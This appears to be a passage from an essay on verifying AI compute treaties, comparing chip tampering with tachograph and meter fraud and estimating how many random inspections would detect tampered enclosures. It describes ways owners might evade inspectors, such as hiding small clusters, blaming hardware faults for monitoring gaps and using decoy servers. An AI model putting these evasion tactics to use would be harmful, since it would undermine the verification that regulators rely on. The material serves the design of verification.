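**Access.** A developer that runs its own data centre has as much access to its chips as a haulier has to a truck. One that rents chips needs the data centre's help to tamper with them, as Maltese householders needed an Enemalta installer's. Shavit writes that an attacker with unlimited access can undermine the features that prove which software a chip is running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists robust anti-tamper measures for AI hardware among its unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that self-destruct when tampered with as moderately feasible, with one to five years of work still needed. The premise that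 the owner has enough access to tamper looks sound for an owner that runs its own data centre.

Money and skill help more with some attacks than others. States could cut open chips and rewire their circuits, but only one chip at a time. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it would put a hidden flaw in every chip from that production run.

The money and time needed per device therefore matter more than the attacker's total budget. A method that cost $1,000 per chip would add about 3 percent to the price of a $30,000 chip, but if each chip took a week of laboratory time, one laboratory would need about 190 years to alter 10,000 chips. Hauliers needed little money or skill to tamper with tachographs, because suppliers sold them magnets and finished defeat devices. AI chips may have too few large owners to support such a market, but a single owner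 with 10,000 chips could afford to develop its own method.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish how common tampering would be. The EU's tachograph figures are compatible with tampering rates anywhere from 0.6 to 15 percent, so "at least as common" is a vague prediction. A percentage is also a poor description of a market with few owners, because one owner's decision can change it so much. If ten owners had equal numbers of chips and one tampered with a tenth of its own, the overall rate would be 1 percent. If that owner tampered with all of its chips, the rate would be 10 percent. Still, the record of the older devices makes it likely that some owner would try.

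### The optimistic argument

Optimists can argue that AI chips would be easier to police than trucks because large numbers of them sit in relatively few places, inspectors could examine them closely and monitor them continuously, and the inspector might be a rival state with a strong incentive to look for tampering.

#### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding the chips themselves is harder. The facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large facilities, and governments could demand records it never saw. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these are probably in ordinary use,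 but a million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

Satellites can help find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The small number of known sites therefore helps mainly with owners who aren't hiding others.

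#### Watching them

Harack and colleagues propose monitoring data centres with cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could reveal tampering without revealing what is being computed. Each device could also answer an encrypted message every few seconds, leaving the owner little time to alter it unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie add that devices could log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Truck inspectors have no comparable monitoring, since they see most trucks only briefly.

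AI hardware often fails, and Harack and colleagues warn that losing contact with a chip is not reliable evidence of tampering. At the fault rate Meta had when it trained Llama 3, a site with 10,000 chips would have four or five faults a day, and the owner could use any of them as an innocent explanation for a gap in contact.

Inspectors can also miss simple deceptions. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors say non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, the plan depended on inspectors checking the stickers but not whether the servers worked. Avellar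 and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check serial numbers, whether the servers work, and the credentials of anyone accompanying them. A secret key in each chip would be better identification than a printed number, since an inspector could test whether the chip holds the key.

#### A rival as inspector

A rival state would have intelligence agencies, whereas Enemalta had no active inspectors' unit. Aarne and Petrie expect these agencies to look for secret data centres, front companies and AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. Informants may also help, as they did in the American Coin case and in Malta. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblower programmes as a verification method, alongside network taps and physical sensors.

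A country with a strong motive to look for violations may still lack the means to find them. The United States wants to find smuggled chips, but Avellar and Grunewald report that its export agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. A rival may also exaggerate what it finds, or refuse to show its evidence, as the British government did in the curfew-tag cases.

#### What owners would refuse

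Secrecy limits all of these methods. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. These owners would probably refuse to let a rival's inspectors copy a chip's memory, and might refuse detailed power measurements too, because someone could use them to extract data. Averaged measurements are safer but give inspectors less information. Harack and colleagues think well-designed tamper sensors would not endanger the owner's secrets, though they accept that cameras and other sensors can have vulnerabilities.

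Shavit expects companies to refuse to show inspectors their training data and models, and suggests that they could remove the storage from a sampled server before sending the server to a neutral site for inspection. This would keep the data secret, but it would also leave the owner alone with the server before inspectors saw it, a problem French police had with trucks they stopped at night.

Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably tell AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Owners could use the exempt chips for forbidden training, just as a haulier could keep an old tachograph in a truck that did only domestic work. The optimistic argument is therefore stronger on detecting opened enclosures than on establishing what the chips inside have calculated.

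### How much tampering is too much

Tachographs can improve road safety even if some drivers tamper with them. Suppose that 10 percent of drivers would work illegal hours without tachographs, and that 2 percent still do so by tampering. The tachographs then prevent four-fifths of the offences. This benefit is smaller than the 98 percent compliance rate suggests, because the drivers who tamper are the ones who most want to break the rules. Each tampered truck adds only a little to the total danger, so halving the rate of tampering roughly halves the harm.

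AI chips are different because one owner can combine them. Ten thousand tampered chips with 10,000 separate owners might do little harm. In one owner's hands they form a large cluster, although they are only 1 percent of a million chips. On Shavit's assumption that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, such a cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months at full speed. (The chip can do about twice as many operations a second if they are less precise.)

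The tolerable rate depends heavily on the rule. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each limit in a year. The lower number assumes the chips run at full speed, and the higher number assumes they run at 40 percent of it.

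| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 32,000-79,000 | 3-8% |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200-7,900 | 0.3-0.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 320-790 | 0.03-0.08% |
| 10²⁴ | 32-79 | 0.003-0.008% |

A tampering rate of 1 percent would therefore be too low for an owner to exceed the highest limit within a year, but more than 100 times the rate needed to exceed the lowest. Newer chips are faster, so an owner would need fewer of them.

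Researchers disagree about whether the limits would have to get stricter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better training methods to reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit. Aarne and Petrie think controlling the most powerful models will probably be enough, because organisations with the most chips will stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones. If they are right, the limit could rise over time, and so could the tolerable number of tampered chips. This depends on whether defence keeps pace. A weaker model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do great harm even if stronger models exist.

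Late detection also does more harm with AI chips than with tachographs. Police who catch a driver with a defeat device can still stop him from driving tired that night. By the time a forbidden training run is discovered, the owner may already have copied the model, and Shavit notes that others could then run it on consumer hardware.

### What random inspections could find

Inspectors don't have to examine every enclosure to catch an owner who has tampered with many. If an owner has tampered with a share *t* of its enclosures, and inspectors recognise a share *r* of the tampered ones they examine, the chance that *n* random inspections find at least one is approximately

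$$1-(1-rt)^n$$

Suppose the owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 enclosures. If inspectors recognise all tampering, 300 inspections have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. If they recognise only half, they need about 600. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95 percent chance, assuming inspectors don't examine the same enclosure twice.

| Tampered enclosures out of 10,000 | Inspectors recognise all tampering | They recognise half | They recognise a fifth |
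|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 5,200 | Impossible: 89% at most |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible: 50% at most | Impossible: 20% at most |

These numbers are encouraging for a limit on very large training runs. If each enclosure holds four H100s, an owner would have to tamper with about 800 enclosures to reach 10²⁶ operations in a year. Inspectors who recognised only a fifth of the tampering they came across would still have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one case in 300 inspections. Random inspection is much less useful against a thief who needs only one enclosure to copy a model.

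The calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of recognising each tampered enclosure. If the owner tampers with all of them in the same way and the inspectors' tests can't detect it, more inspections won't help. ENEL's first examination of Malta's altered meters, for example, didn't detect the tampering. Inspectors would need to take some enclosures apart in a laboratory and change their tests often enough that owners couldn't prepare for them.

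Thorough examinations need more staff. Shavit estimates that checking the whole world for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If a thorough examination took a week, the programme would need more than 4,600.

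If inspectors wrongly identified tampering in 1 percent of sound enclosures, 300 inspections of an honest owner's enclosures would produce three false alarms on average. A second laboratory would therefore have to confirm each finding.

Inspections that sample only declared chips would miss tampering in undeclared ones. An owner with 10,000 untouched enclosures and a hidden warehouse of chips would pass every inspection. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing chips from manufacturers' sales records and asking the owner to produce them, so that a hidden chip would show up as missing. This would work best for chips that manufacturers had tracked from the factory. Owners could still claim that a few chips had been lost or scrapped, and 32 missing H100s could be enough to violate the strictest proposed limit.
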